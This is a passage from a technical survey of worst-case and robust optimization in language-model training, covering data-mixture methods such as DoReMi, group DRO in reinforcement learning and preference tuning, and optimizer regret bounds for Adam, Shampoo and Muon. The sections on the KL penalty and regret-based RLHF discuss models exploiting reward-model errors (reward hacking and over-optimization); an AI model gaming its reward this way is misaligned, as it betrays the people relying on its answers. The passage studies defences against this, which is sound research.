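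Subtracting the reference model's loss from the proxy's seems to matter. In tests with 280-million-parameter models, Xie and colleagues tried using the proxy's loss alone, which favours the hardest domains, and the negative of the reference model's loss alone, which favours the easiest. Neither version matched DoReMi's accuracy.

A larger proxy did not always help. The 8-billion-parameter model had an average log-perplexity of 1.64 with the default weights, 1.40 with weights from a 280-million-parameter proxy, and 1.54 with weights from a 1-billion-parameter proxy. The larger proxy was also a poor model in its own right:

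| Models with 1 billion parameters | Average log-perplexity | Log-perplexity on the worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, default weights | 1.87 | 1.94 |
| Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| Ordinary training, DoReMi weights | 1.83 | 1.92 |

Group DRO produced a worse model than ordinary training, even on the worst domain, but its weights were still useful. Xie and colleagues suspect the model was worse because the proxy is trained with reweighted losses, while the main model is trained on resampled data.

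On the eight-domain corpus behind Google's GLaM model, the weights from DoReMi's first round performed about as well as uniform weights. A second round, with a new reference model trained on the first round's weights, produced weights that performed as well as those Google had tuned on downstream tasks, including some used in the evaluation.

### Reusing the published weights

DoReMi's published weights did not transfer well to another setup. Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested them in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* by training models with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of The Pile. Test perplexity was 0.7% higher with the published weights than with the default weights. They then obtained DoReMi weights recomputed for their own tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of 256,000. These lowered perplexity by 2.6%. It was an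 open question why the tokenizer mattered this much.

The default weights gave the best perplexity on seven of the 22 domains and the worst on seven, while the recomputed weights gave neither the best nor the worst on 17. One would expect such even results from a method that protects the worst case.

Albalak and colleagues also proposed a method that changes the mixture during the main run, and it had 2.4% lower validation perplexity than the recomputed DoReMi weights. It uses Exp3, an algorithm related to Hedge for learners who see only the loss of the option they picked. Surprisingly, the method rewards domains for high raw loss. But Exp3's learning rate shrinks over time, and the mixture ended up closer to uniform than the default weights, so the noisiest domains never dominated it.

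### Average perplexity as the yardstick

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the most critical test of DoReMi in *Aioli*. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains from SlimPajama, another public corpus. They allowed each method up to ten extra training runs to find its mixture, of which DoReMi needs two. The table shows average test perplexity with uniform sampling, and the change with DoReMi and with their own method, Aioli.

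| Domains | Uniform | DoReMi | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| GitHub, C4 (web text) | 36.0 | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| arXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| CommonCrawl (web text), GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | −0.2 |
| All seven domains | 26.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

DoReMi did better than uniform sampling in three settings and worse in three. It did much worse in two of them, both with mixtures of code and web text. The other existing methods were also inconsistent, and even a grid search with ten full runs did worse than uniform sampling in two settings.

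DoReMi is not designed to minimize average perplexity, so these results don't show whether it achieved its own goal. An average of perplexities also depends mostly on the hardest domains, because perplexity is exponential in the loss. If two domains have perplexities of 60 and 6, cutting the loss by 0.1 on the first lowers the average by 2.9, while the same cut on the second lowers it by only 0.3. A method that moves weight from web text to code, because the code has more excess loss, will score poorly on this measure.

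Chen and colleagues trace the inconsistency to assumptions about how domains affect each other. They model the loss on domain $i$ after the next round of training as

$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^t - b\sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of domain $j$ and $A_{ij}$ measures how much training on $j$ helps with $i$. DoReMi's update is the right step for lowering the average loss if $A_{ii}$ is the excess loss on domain $i$ and every other entry is zero, so that training on Wikipedia helps only with Wikipedia. Real domains do help each other, and Xie and colleagues relied on such transfer to explain their own results. Aioli instead estimates $A$ during training, by trying several mixtures in short bursts and recording how each loss responds.

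DoReMi's two large deficits against uniform sampling were smaller when its search was shorter. In a second experiment, all the methods had to find their mixtures with at most half the steps of one full run. These deficits fell from 5.3 to 1.8 and from 6.9 to 1.2, but DoReMi's deficit on the full corpus grew from 0.7 to 2.3.

Five of the six settings used only about 82 million tokens, or half a token per parameter, compared with 13 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter DoReMi model. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) found that uniform sampling is very effective at small token budgets, but that only some uniform mixtures remain good at larger ones. Uniform sampling may therefore have been an unusually strong baseline here. The paper also reports that UniMax, which spreads the budget as evenly as possible while capping how often any source repeats,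 outperformed later, more elaborate methods.

### Fitting the mixture to benchmark scores

The main alternative to DoReMi is ordinary regression. RegMix trains hundreds of very small models on random mixtures, fits a function that predicts performance from the mixture weights, and picks the mixture with the best prediction. NVIDIA's version, *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), first groups web documents by meaning. It then trains 112 proxy models over three rounds, and each later round concentrates on mixtures that the regression predicts will perform well.

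Two papers compare these methods with DoReMi on benchmark accuracy. Diao and colleagues took models already trained on 10 trillion tokens and trained them on 40 billion more. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 150 billion tokens from 17 domains of The Pile.

| Average accuracy (%) | Baseline | DoReMi | RegMix | The paper's own method |
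|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues, 350 million parameters | 52.2 (random) | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| Diao and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | 57.9 (random) | 59.2 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | 45.8 (manual) | 47.9 | 48.2 | 48.5 |

DoReMi beats the simple baseline in every comparison and trails RegMix by 0.2 to 0.4 points. CLIMB's lead over DoReMi is larger, but CLIMB tuned its mixture on validation questions from three of the six benchmarks, whereas DoReMi used no information about the tasks. This advantage doesn't explain the whole lead, because for the larger model CLIMB was ahead by 1.3 points on the three benchmarks it had tuned for and by 1.2 on the other three. The ranking again depends on the measure, since DoReMi had slightly lower perplexity than CLIMB on both language-modelling tests at that size.

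Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on The Pile's web text alone. It scored 47.8%, achieving 95% of DoReMi's gain over the manual weights without any optimization of the mixture. Much of DoReMi's original success may therefore be due to default weights that included too little web text. However, the DoReMi weights in this comparison, 61% for web text and 7% for Wikipedia, match the ones published in 2023, so the test may understate what DoReMi can do if Yuan and colleagues used a different tokenizer.

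When they restricted the target to GitHub code and a collection of company emails, DoReMi scored 38.2%, ahead of the manual weights at 37.7% and RegMix at 33.2%. Regression methods like RegMix assume that the best mixture for a small run is also best for a large one, and this failed for the emails. They say DoReMi's weakness is that its weights fluctuate sharply during training and take a long time to average out. The large step size may be part of the reason.

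### What a developer chose

Yuan and colleagues report that the developers of GPT-3 and Llama 2 set their mixtures by hand. According to Xie and colleagues, Google tuned the GLaM mixture on downstream tasks and also used it for PaLM. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in much more detail how they chose mixtures at the Allen Institute for AI while developing Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

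They train proxy models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, using at least three runs per domain. They then fit a separate curve to each of 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering,

$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + e^{A_i \cdot p},$$

where $\hat f_i(p)$ is the predicted error on task $i$, measured by how many bits the model needs to encode the correct answer. The final mixture solves

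$$\min_p \; \frac{1}{52}\sum_{i=1}^{52} \hat f_i(p) + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_j \le \frac{kN_j}{T}.$$

Here $p_0$ weights each domain by its size, $N_j$ is the number of tokens available in domain $j$, and $T$ is the length of the planned run. With $k = 4$, no document repeats more than four times on average. DoReMi has no such limit, and it multiplied the share of YouTube subtitles by 12. The fitted curves are imperfect, so the penalty keeps the mixture close to $p_0$. Without the penalty, the solver found mixtures with lower predicted error but higher actual error.

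The developers kept adding, removing and revising data sets, so they also needed a way to update the mixture with little compute. They froze the proportions among the unchanged domains and recomputed only the rest. In a test with five successive updates, ending with 64 domains, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Recomputing everything each time took 832 proxy runs and improved the average task score by 12.2% over sampling in proportion to size. Reusing old proportions took 216 runs and improved the score by 11.6%. An intermediate version improved it by 12.0%, and its best mixture needed 3.05 times fewer steps to match the final score of proportional sampling.

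Olmix gives two reasons for preferring this approach to dynamic methods such as DoReMi. *Aioli*, an earlier paper with the same first author, had suggested that their update rules were not optimal, and developers generally consider regression on separate runs simpler to implement. Olmix's main comparison is with proportional sampling, so its gains do not show that regression beats DoReMi. The difference in compute may also matter. As published, DoReMi trains both small models for as many steps as the final run. For a final run of a trillion tokens, that takes about 30 times as much compute as the 195 small runs that Olmix recommends for 64 domains, though Xie and colleagues suggest that DoReMi could stop early.

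Instead of the average error over tasks, the method could minimize the largest predicted error on any task, or the largest excess over a reference mixture, using the same proxy runs. The problem would still be convex because each task has its own convex curve.

### Minimax over target tasks

Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, bring the worst case back, but the opponent now weights target tasks instead of training domains. It favours the task that is improving most slowly, as measured by the relative fall in loss from one step to the next:

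$$r_i = \frac{L_i(\theta_t) - L_i(\theta_{t+1})}{L_i(\theta_t)}.$$

The algorithm then raises the weights of training domains whose gradients help the favoured tasks. It updates both sets of weights multiplicatively, as Hedge does. Dividing each task's fall in loss by its current loss makes hard and easy tasks more comparable. A fall from 4.0 to 3.9 is larger in absolute terms than a fall from 1.0 to 0.95 but smaller in relative terms, so the opponent favours the harder task. GRAPE needs no reference model, and updating the weights every 100 steps adds about 15% to the number of gradient computations.

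The most informative comparison is with DoGE, a similar method that gives all target tasks equal weight. The table shows average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks, with five worked examples per prompt.

| Average accuracy (%) | Uniform | DoGE | RegMix | CLIMB's mixture | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 40.9 | 42.5 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| 700 million parameters | 48.1 | 48.7 | – | – | 49.6 |

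At the larger size, GRAPE matched uniform sampling with about 40% fewer tokens. DoGE improved on uniform sampling in only three of the six tasks and lost 2.6 points on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. GRAPE was at least as good as uniform sampling on all six, so the opponent seems to have prevented gains on some tasks from causing losses on others. However, GRAPE's lead over DoGE shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8 as the models grew, and the larger models trained on only 7.8 billion tokens.

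In another experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on text in six widely spoken languages to prepare it for eight others, including Turkish, Polish and Ukrainian. GRAPE gave lower perplexity than uniform sampling and DoGE on all eight. Turkish, which has no close relative among the six source languages, kept a high task weight throughout.

Rate of improvement does not fully solve the problem that excess loss was meant to fix. A task whose loss is already close to its entropy improves at a rate near zero, so the opponent keeps raising its weight even though there is almost nothing left to learn. Late in training, Fan and colleagues' larger model concentrated on a single difficult task, which they suggest may reflect greater sensitivity to conflicts between tasks.

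## Experiments on worst-case objectives in post-training

DRO can address two uncertainties in post-training by reinforcement learning. Users may send different prompts from those in training, and the reward for an answer may be wrong, so the opponent can choose the prompts or the reward. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the reward is a score from a reward model, a network trained on a limited number of human comparisons to predict which answer people prefer.

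### Harder prompts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, draws several answers to each prompt. It standardizes their rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The "group" is the set of answers to one prompt, not a group in the sense of group DRO.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, combined the two methods. They sorted prompts into ten difficulty groups by how often the model had recently found a correct answer within eight attempts, and moved prompts between groups as the model improved. One version multiplies the updates from each group by an exponential of its recent average loss, much as group DRO does. The other varies how many answers the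 model generates per prompt in each group, keeping the average at four. Their analysis shows that the gradient is least noisy when this number is proportional to the standard deviation of the gradient from a single answer. If two equally common groups have single-answer variances of 1 and 9, the best allocation is 2 and 6 answers, which lowers the average variance from 1.25 to 1.

Three Qwen3 base models were trained on about 14,000 maths problems. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct on the test benchmarks.

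| Success within eight attempts (%) | GRPO | Reweighted prompts | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Average accuracy also rose on all six benchmarks at every size. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint and measure average, not worst-case, performance. Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only for a small test of the reweighting version on the MATH benchmark. It was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a more standard form of group DRO and 39.6% with their method.

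The opponent probably wasn't targeting the worst group. Its weights depend on GRPO's training loss, not on the error rate. Standardized rewards average to zero for every prompt, so at the start of an update this loss is the same for easy and hard prompts, apart from a penalty for moving away from the original model. If every attempt at a prompt fails, the standardized rewards are all zero, and the model learns nothing from them however much weight the prompt gets. In the experiments, the weight shifted towards problems that the model solved within eight attempts 60–90% of the time. This looks more like a curriculum, which trains a model on problems at the edge of its ability, than protection against the worst case. Plain GRPO was the only baseline in the main experiments, so a simpler rule that favoured the same problems might have done as well.

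### Groups of users and noisy preferences

If users disagree about what makes a good answer, training on their average preference may serve a minority badly. Ramesh and co-authors proposed a group DRO method for this problem in 2024. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO computes a margin $m$, which is how much more the model favours the preferred answer than a fixed reference model does, and minimizes $\log(1 + e^{-m})$.

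Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, tested group reweighting alone and together with two other defences, one against changes in the prompts and one against wrong preference labels. When group proportions changed at test time, worst-group accuracy for a 0.5-billion-parameter model was 76.2% with DPO, 76.8% with group reweighting, 80.4% with the prompt defence and 81.7% with all three defences. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it was 83.4% with or without group reweighting. The groups were six clusters that an algorithm found in a data set of emotional text, and reward functions generated the preferences. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about real disagreements between users, but its results give no sign that group reweighting was the useful part of the combined method.

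The defence against wrong labels lets the opponent flip a share $\rho$ of them, which adds $\rho\max(m, 0)$ to the loss, where $m$ is the margin. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the robust loss is lowest at $m = \log((1-\rho)/\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the best margin is 2.94, or 95% confidence in the label. On an 8-billion-parameter model with $\rho = 0.005$, the full method raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 75.4 to 79.6. It improved the scores on five other benchmarks by at most 1.2 points. About half of the IFEval gain remained without the label defence ($\rho = 0$).

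### Difficult parts of an answer

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, let the opponent reweight parts of answers. They split each answer at tokens the model had given a probability below 5%, since these often mark a new reasoning step, and applied χ² or KL DRO to the losses of the resulting pieces. A piece has a high loss when it earned less reward than expected, so the model learns more from mistakes than from successes.

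One experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 10,000 maths examples. On the harder problems of MATH-500, accuracy was 18.0% with the non-robust version of the method, 18.8% with the KL version and 22.4% with the χ² version. The χ² gain amounts to 22 problems out of 500, from a single training run. When the training and test problems came from the same source, neither robust version improved on the non-robust one. On a coding benchmark, the χ² version raised accuracy from 60.6% to 69.0%, but ordinary training on worked examples reached 69.4%. These results are not enough to show that the opponent helps.

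### What the KL penalty guards against

RLHF already includes a widely used safeguard against errors in the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective,

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for each answer $y$ to a prompt and $\hat r$ is the learned reward. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is often the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty discourages the model from finding unusual answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model.

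Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that this objective is also a worst-case one. Let an opponent subtract $\Delta(y)$ from the reward of each answer, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\right] \le 1.$$

The lowest expected reward the opponent can force equals the penalized objective. Here the model picks the distribution and the opponent picks the reward, unlike in DRO over a KL ball.

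Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, their learned rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time, and the penalized objective is 0.62. The opponent's worst-case choice lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62. Both rewards are then 0.62, so the model can't gain by changing its policy.

The condition forces the opponent to raise some rewards to lower others. It also limits how far any reward can fall. For an answer that the reference model gives with probability $p$, the reduction must be less than $\beta\log(1/p)$, or $13.8\beta$ for an answer that appears once in a million attempts. If the reward model overrates that answer by $50\beta$, the guarantee doesn't cover the error. A smaller $\beta$ leaves the model freer to improve but protects it against a smaller set of errors. Brekelmans and colleagues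 illustrated the result with one-step choices and a small grid world, not language models.

An error that is equal for all answers changes nothing about which answer is best. Allowing for such errors gives a more general bound on the true reward $r^*$ of any policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{(\hat r - r^*)/\beta}\right].$$

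If the reward model's overestimates have heavy tails, the last term is infinite and the bound is useless. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty itself can fail in this case, because some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet are no better than it.

Suppose the probability that the reference model's answer has a learned reward above $t$ falls as $1/t^2$. A policy can raise its average reward by 10 by giving answers with rewards of about a million once in 100,000 attempts. The reference model gives such answers about once in $10^{12}$ attempts, but the policy's KL divergence from it is only about 0.00015, because the policy so rarely departs from the reference. If rewards followed a standard normal distribution, the same change would require a divergence of about 5 million.

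Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then the best policy's quality grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. They used an open reward model to score 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and the scores were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, so the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works with flawed rewards. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, removes heavy tails, though a faulty test can still reward wrong answers.

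Other penalties may work better than the KL penalty in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared it with a penalty on large gradients, tuning the strength of each, and found that the gradient penalty did significantly better when the reward model was weak.

### Regret instead of worst-case reward

A more direct approach is to specify how wrong the learned reward might be and optimize against the worst possibility. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this is too pessimistic. For each prompt, they let the opponent change the rewards of all possible answers by a total of at most $\delta$. Under plain DRO, the opponent takes the whole amount from the answer that the model gives most often, so the model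 maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \delta \max_y \pi(y).$$

The penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, so it is just as large for a model that always gives the best answer as for one that always gives the worst.

They propose to minimize the largest regret instead, comparing the policy with the best one for the same altered rewards. Taking reward away from a good answer also hurts the policy in the comparison, so the opponent does better to raise the reward of a good answer that the model seldom gives. The largest regret is

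$$\delta + \max_y\left\{\hat r(y) - \delta\pi(y)\right\} - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r].$$

Suppose answers A and B have learned rewards of 3 and 2, and $\delta = 2$:

| Policy | Learned reward | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A 75%, B 25% | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

DRO selects the even split despite the evidence that A is better. The regret rule hedges but still favours A. Wang and colleagues proved that if the reward model ranks all the answers correctly, even with inaccurate scores, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the DRO policy's. With a very large $\delta$, though, the regret policy also comes close to giving every possible answer equal probability, and most of those answers would be gibberish.

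There are far too many possible answers to list, so the algorithm uses only the ones that GRPO samples. It adds a bonus to each learned reward, with larger bonuses for answers the opponent would be most likely to promote. The allowance $\delta$ grows with the KL divergence from the initial model, since the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar answers.

The experiment tested whether this reduces over-optimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising after the true quality of the answers starts to fall. The policy was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a second, larger reward model stood in for human judgement. The table shows improvements over the initial model at the point where the second model's score was highest, averaged over five runs.

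| Method | Learned reward | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older standard method | 2.35 | 1.20 |
| GRPO | 2.80 | 1.27 |
| Average of several reward models | 2.55 | 0.94 |
| Plain DRO | 2.55 | 0.79 |
| Regret, bonus for one answer only | 2.42 | 1.17 |
| Regret, full method | 2.53 | 1.43 |

Plain DRO was the worst of the nine methods Wang and colleagues tested, which supports the argument that it is too pessimistic. Their full regret method was the best, but the simpler version did worse than GRPO, so the benefit depends on the details of the algorithm. They also used the second reward model to choose settings and to estimate the initial $\delta$, which may have favoured their method. None of the training losses included an explicit KL penalty, the usual safeguard, so the experiment doesn't show whether regret works better than that penalty.

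### Scale and adoption

The studies are hard to compare because they measure success in different ways:

| Study | Parameters | Main baselines | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panaganti and colleagues | 1.7–8 billion | GRPO | Accuracy on maths and science benchmarks |
| Jian and Yang | 0.5–8 billion | DPO and robust variants | Average and worst-group accuracy on preferences |
| Jin and colleagues | 8 billion | Six other training methods | Accuracy on maths, science and coding benchmarks |
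| Wang and colleagues | 0.5 billion | PPO, GRPO and reward-model ensembles | Score from a second reward model |

Only Jian and Yang used worst-group accuracy as a main measure, and they did so only for models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. None of the four studies reports that a frontier developer trains with an explicit worst-case objective over prompts, users or rewards. Panaganti and colleagues work at Tencent, a large technology company, but describe their study as exploratory. Even the KL penalty is no longer universal. Wang and colleagues cite two large-scale reasoning projects from 2025 that trained without it. The researchers on one of these projects argued that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better.

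## What published training recipes use

Published pretraining recipes minimize the average loss, but several of their standard components come from worst-case theory. The theoretical guarantees may not hold in practice, because developers often change the algorithms or use them where the theorems' assumptions fail.

### From AdaGrad to Adam

The regret bound for online gradient descent with a fixed step size $\eta$ is, for a single parameter, $D^2/(2\eta) + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_t g_t^2$. The best step size is therefore $D/\sqrt{\sum_t g_t^2}$, which depends on gradients that the learner has not seen yet. AdaGrad, which two groups published in 2010 and 2011, uses the gradients so far, separately for each parameter $i$:

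$$\theta_{t+1,i} = \theta_{t,i} - \eta\,\frac{g_{t,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s \le t} g_{s,i}^2}}.$$

For convex losses, each parameter contributes at most $\sqrt{2}\,D\sqrt{\sum_t g_{t,i}^2}$ to AdaGrad's regret when $\eta = D/\sqrt{2}$. If a parameter matters only for a rare word, its gradient might equal 1 during 100 of 10,000 rounds and 0 during the rest. AdaGrad's bound for that parameter is then about $14D$, compared with about $50D$ for a fixed step size of $D/100$, the natural choice for gradients of up to 1.

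AdaGrad's sum can only grow, so its steps keep shrinking even if the early gradients were unusually large. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, replaces the sum with moving averages:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $m_t$ mostly reflects the last 10 gradients and $v_t$ the last 20. AdamW, the usual version today, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

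Kingma and Ba's paper included a proof that Adam's average regret goes to zero for convex losses. In 2018, Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed that the proof was wrong and gave a sequence of losses on which the claim fails.

### A sequence on which Adam fails

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) gives a simpler counterexample. The learner picks a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and the losses are linear, with slopes $2+\delta$, −1 and −1 repeating forever. The three losses add up to $\delta\theta$, so the best fixed choice is −1. Adam drifts to +1, where it loses $\delta$ in every cycle while the best choice gains $\delta$. Its average regret per round therefore tends to $2\delta/3$.

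Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ causes the drift. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$, every step has the same size regardless of the slope, so Adam takes one step left and two steps right. Longer averages weaken this effect but do not remove it, because $v_t$ is always highest just after the large slope. The table shows the cycle the averages settle into for $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, with $\delta = 0$.

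| Slope | $m$ | $\sqrt{v}$ | $m/\sqrt{v}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.107 | 1.432 | 0.0747 |
| −1 | −0.004 | 1.414 | −0.0026 |
| −1 | −0.103 | 1.396 | −0.0740 |
| Sum | 0 | | −0.0019 |

The values of $m$ cancel, but after the division they leave a small movement to the right, while a positive $\delta$ pushes the other way. With these settings, Adam goes to the wrong end only if $\delta$ is below about 0.0027, so the average regret in this example is less than 0.002. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but the failure it demonstrates at common settings is tiny.

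The 2018 counterexample required $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, which the settings for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all satisfy. It also needed a slope that grows with the length of the averages, to about 20 for $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 1,000 for $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Heilman and Mohanty's version works for every $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ below 1, with slopes no steeper than 3. In their version, Adam also fails when each slope is drawn independently at random with the same frequencies, rather than in a hostile order, so shuffling the data does not prevent the failure.

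They extend the result to AdamW and to Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices. With a single parameter, Muon's update is the sign of the momentum, so for small $\delta$ it too takes one step left and two steps right. In all these results, the losses are constructed after $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are fixed. They cite other work showing that if the losses are fixed first, one can choose $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ so that Adam converges.

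Reddi, Kale and Kumar also proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest $v_t$ so far. In the example, this maximum soon stops changing, so all three gradients are divided by the same number and the learner moves to −1, as it should. For convex losses, AMSGrad's regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ if $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$. Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still appears to be more widely used.

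### A different guarantee for Adam

Ahn, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave Adam another theoretical basis in *Understanding Adam optimizer via Online Learning of Updates*. They let the online learner choose the update $\Delta_t$ instead of the parameters. Its loss in each round is the gradient times the update, which approximates the change in the training loss. The best update changes during training, so they measure dynamic regret, which compares the learner with a changing sequence of updates.

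Follow-the-regularized-leader with a quadratic penalty picks an update proportional to minus the sum of all past gradients. This sum gives old gradients as much weight as new ones, which makes the learner slow to respond when the best update changes. Ahn and colleagues therefore discount the old gradients and choose the step size in the style of AdaGrad:

$$\Delta_t = -\alpha\,\frac{\sum_{s \le t}\beta^{t-s}g_s}{\sqrt{\sum_{s \le t}(\beta^{t-s}g_s)^2}}.$$

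This is Adam with $\beta_1 = \beta$ and $\beta_2 = \beta^2$, apart from constants and minor details. So the discounting that invalidated Adam's original regret bound is useful for dynamic regret.

If updates have size at most $D$, gradients have size at most $G$, and the comparison sequence changes by a total of $P$, the dynamic regret over $T$ rounds is of order

$$\frac{DG}{\sqrt{1-\beta}} + \frac{GP}{1-\beta} + \sqrt{1-\beta}\,DGT.$$

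For a fixed $\beta$, the last term grows linearly with $T$, so the average regret may not go to zero. If the comparison never changes, setting $1-\beta = 1/T$ gives the usual regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

The formula $\beta_2 = \beta_1^2$ pairs $\beta_1 = 0.9$ with $\beta_2 = 0.81$, whereas many recipes use $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Nguyen (2025), in *How to Set β1, β2 in Adam*, extended the analysis to settings where $\beta_2 \neq \beta_1^2$ and showed that the new bounds are tight in the worst case. The formula gives the best bound if the opponent fixes the gradients in advance, but not always if the opponent reacts to the learner. In real training, the gradients depend on earlier updates but aren't chosen to harm the learner.

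Dynamic regret bounds lead to guarantees for nonconvex losses, but the early guarantees covered modified versions of Adam that left out its bias correction, which rescales the first steps. Many of these versions also added a clipping step. Liu's 2026 proof covers the original Adam, except that the learning rate at each step is multiplied by a random factor drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. About one step in ten would then be less than a tenth of its usual size. The proof also guarantees only that Adam approaches a point where a suitable average of nearby gradients is small, which is much weaker than guaranteeing a low training loss.

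### Shampoo and Muon

AdaGrad and Adam treat a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers. Shampoo, from 2018, uses its structure. If $G_t$ is the gradient for a matrix, Shampoo accumulates $L_t = \sum_{s \le t} G_s G_s^\top$ and $R_t = \sum_{s \le t} G_s^\top G_s$, and moves the weights along

$$-L_t^{-1/4}\,G_t\,R_t^{-1/4}.$$

*Adaptive Matrix Online Learning through Smoothing with Guarantees for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Jiang, Mhammedi and colleagues, 2026) gives regret bounds for Shampoo and for a variant that uses only the left-hand factor. The variant has the strongest known guarantee when the learner must keep the largest singular value of its matrix below a limit. Enforcing that limit requires a computationally intensive projection at every step. Practitioners often skip the projection, and the worst-case bound then no longer holds.

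Muon (Jordan et al., 2024) computes a momentum matrix $B = U\Sigma V^\top$ and replaces it with $UV^\top$, which sets every singular value to 1. Shampoo would do the same to the latest gradient if it kept no earlier ones, because its two preconditioners would cancel $\Sigma$.

Computing singular values at every step would be slow, so developers use an iteration that needs only matrix products. The version in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of open models, first scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1. It then applies

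$$s \mapsto 3.4445\,s - 4.775\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

to every singular value eight times, followed by two steps with gentler coefficients. A singular value of 0.01 reaches 1.09 after four steps, then moves between about 0.7 and 1.1 until the last two steps bring it to 1.00.

Jiang and colleagues show that if the learner chooses updates, as in the analysis of Adam, Muon is follow-the-leader with a cap on the singular values. Its regret can therefore grow in proportion to $T$, so this link to online learning does not give Muon a good guarantee. Jiang and colleagues also derive two related optimizers, Pion and Leon, that smooth out follow-the-leader's jumps and have guarantees for nonconvex losses.

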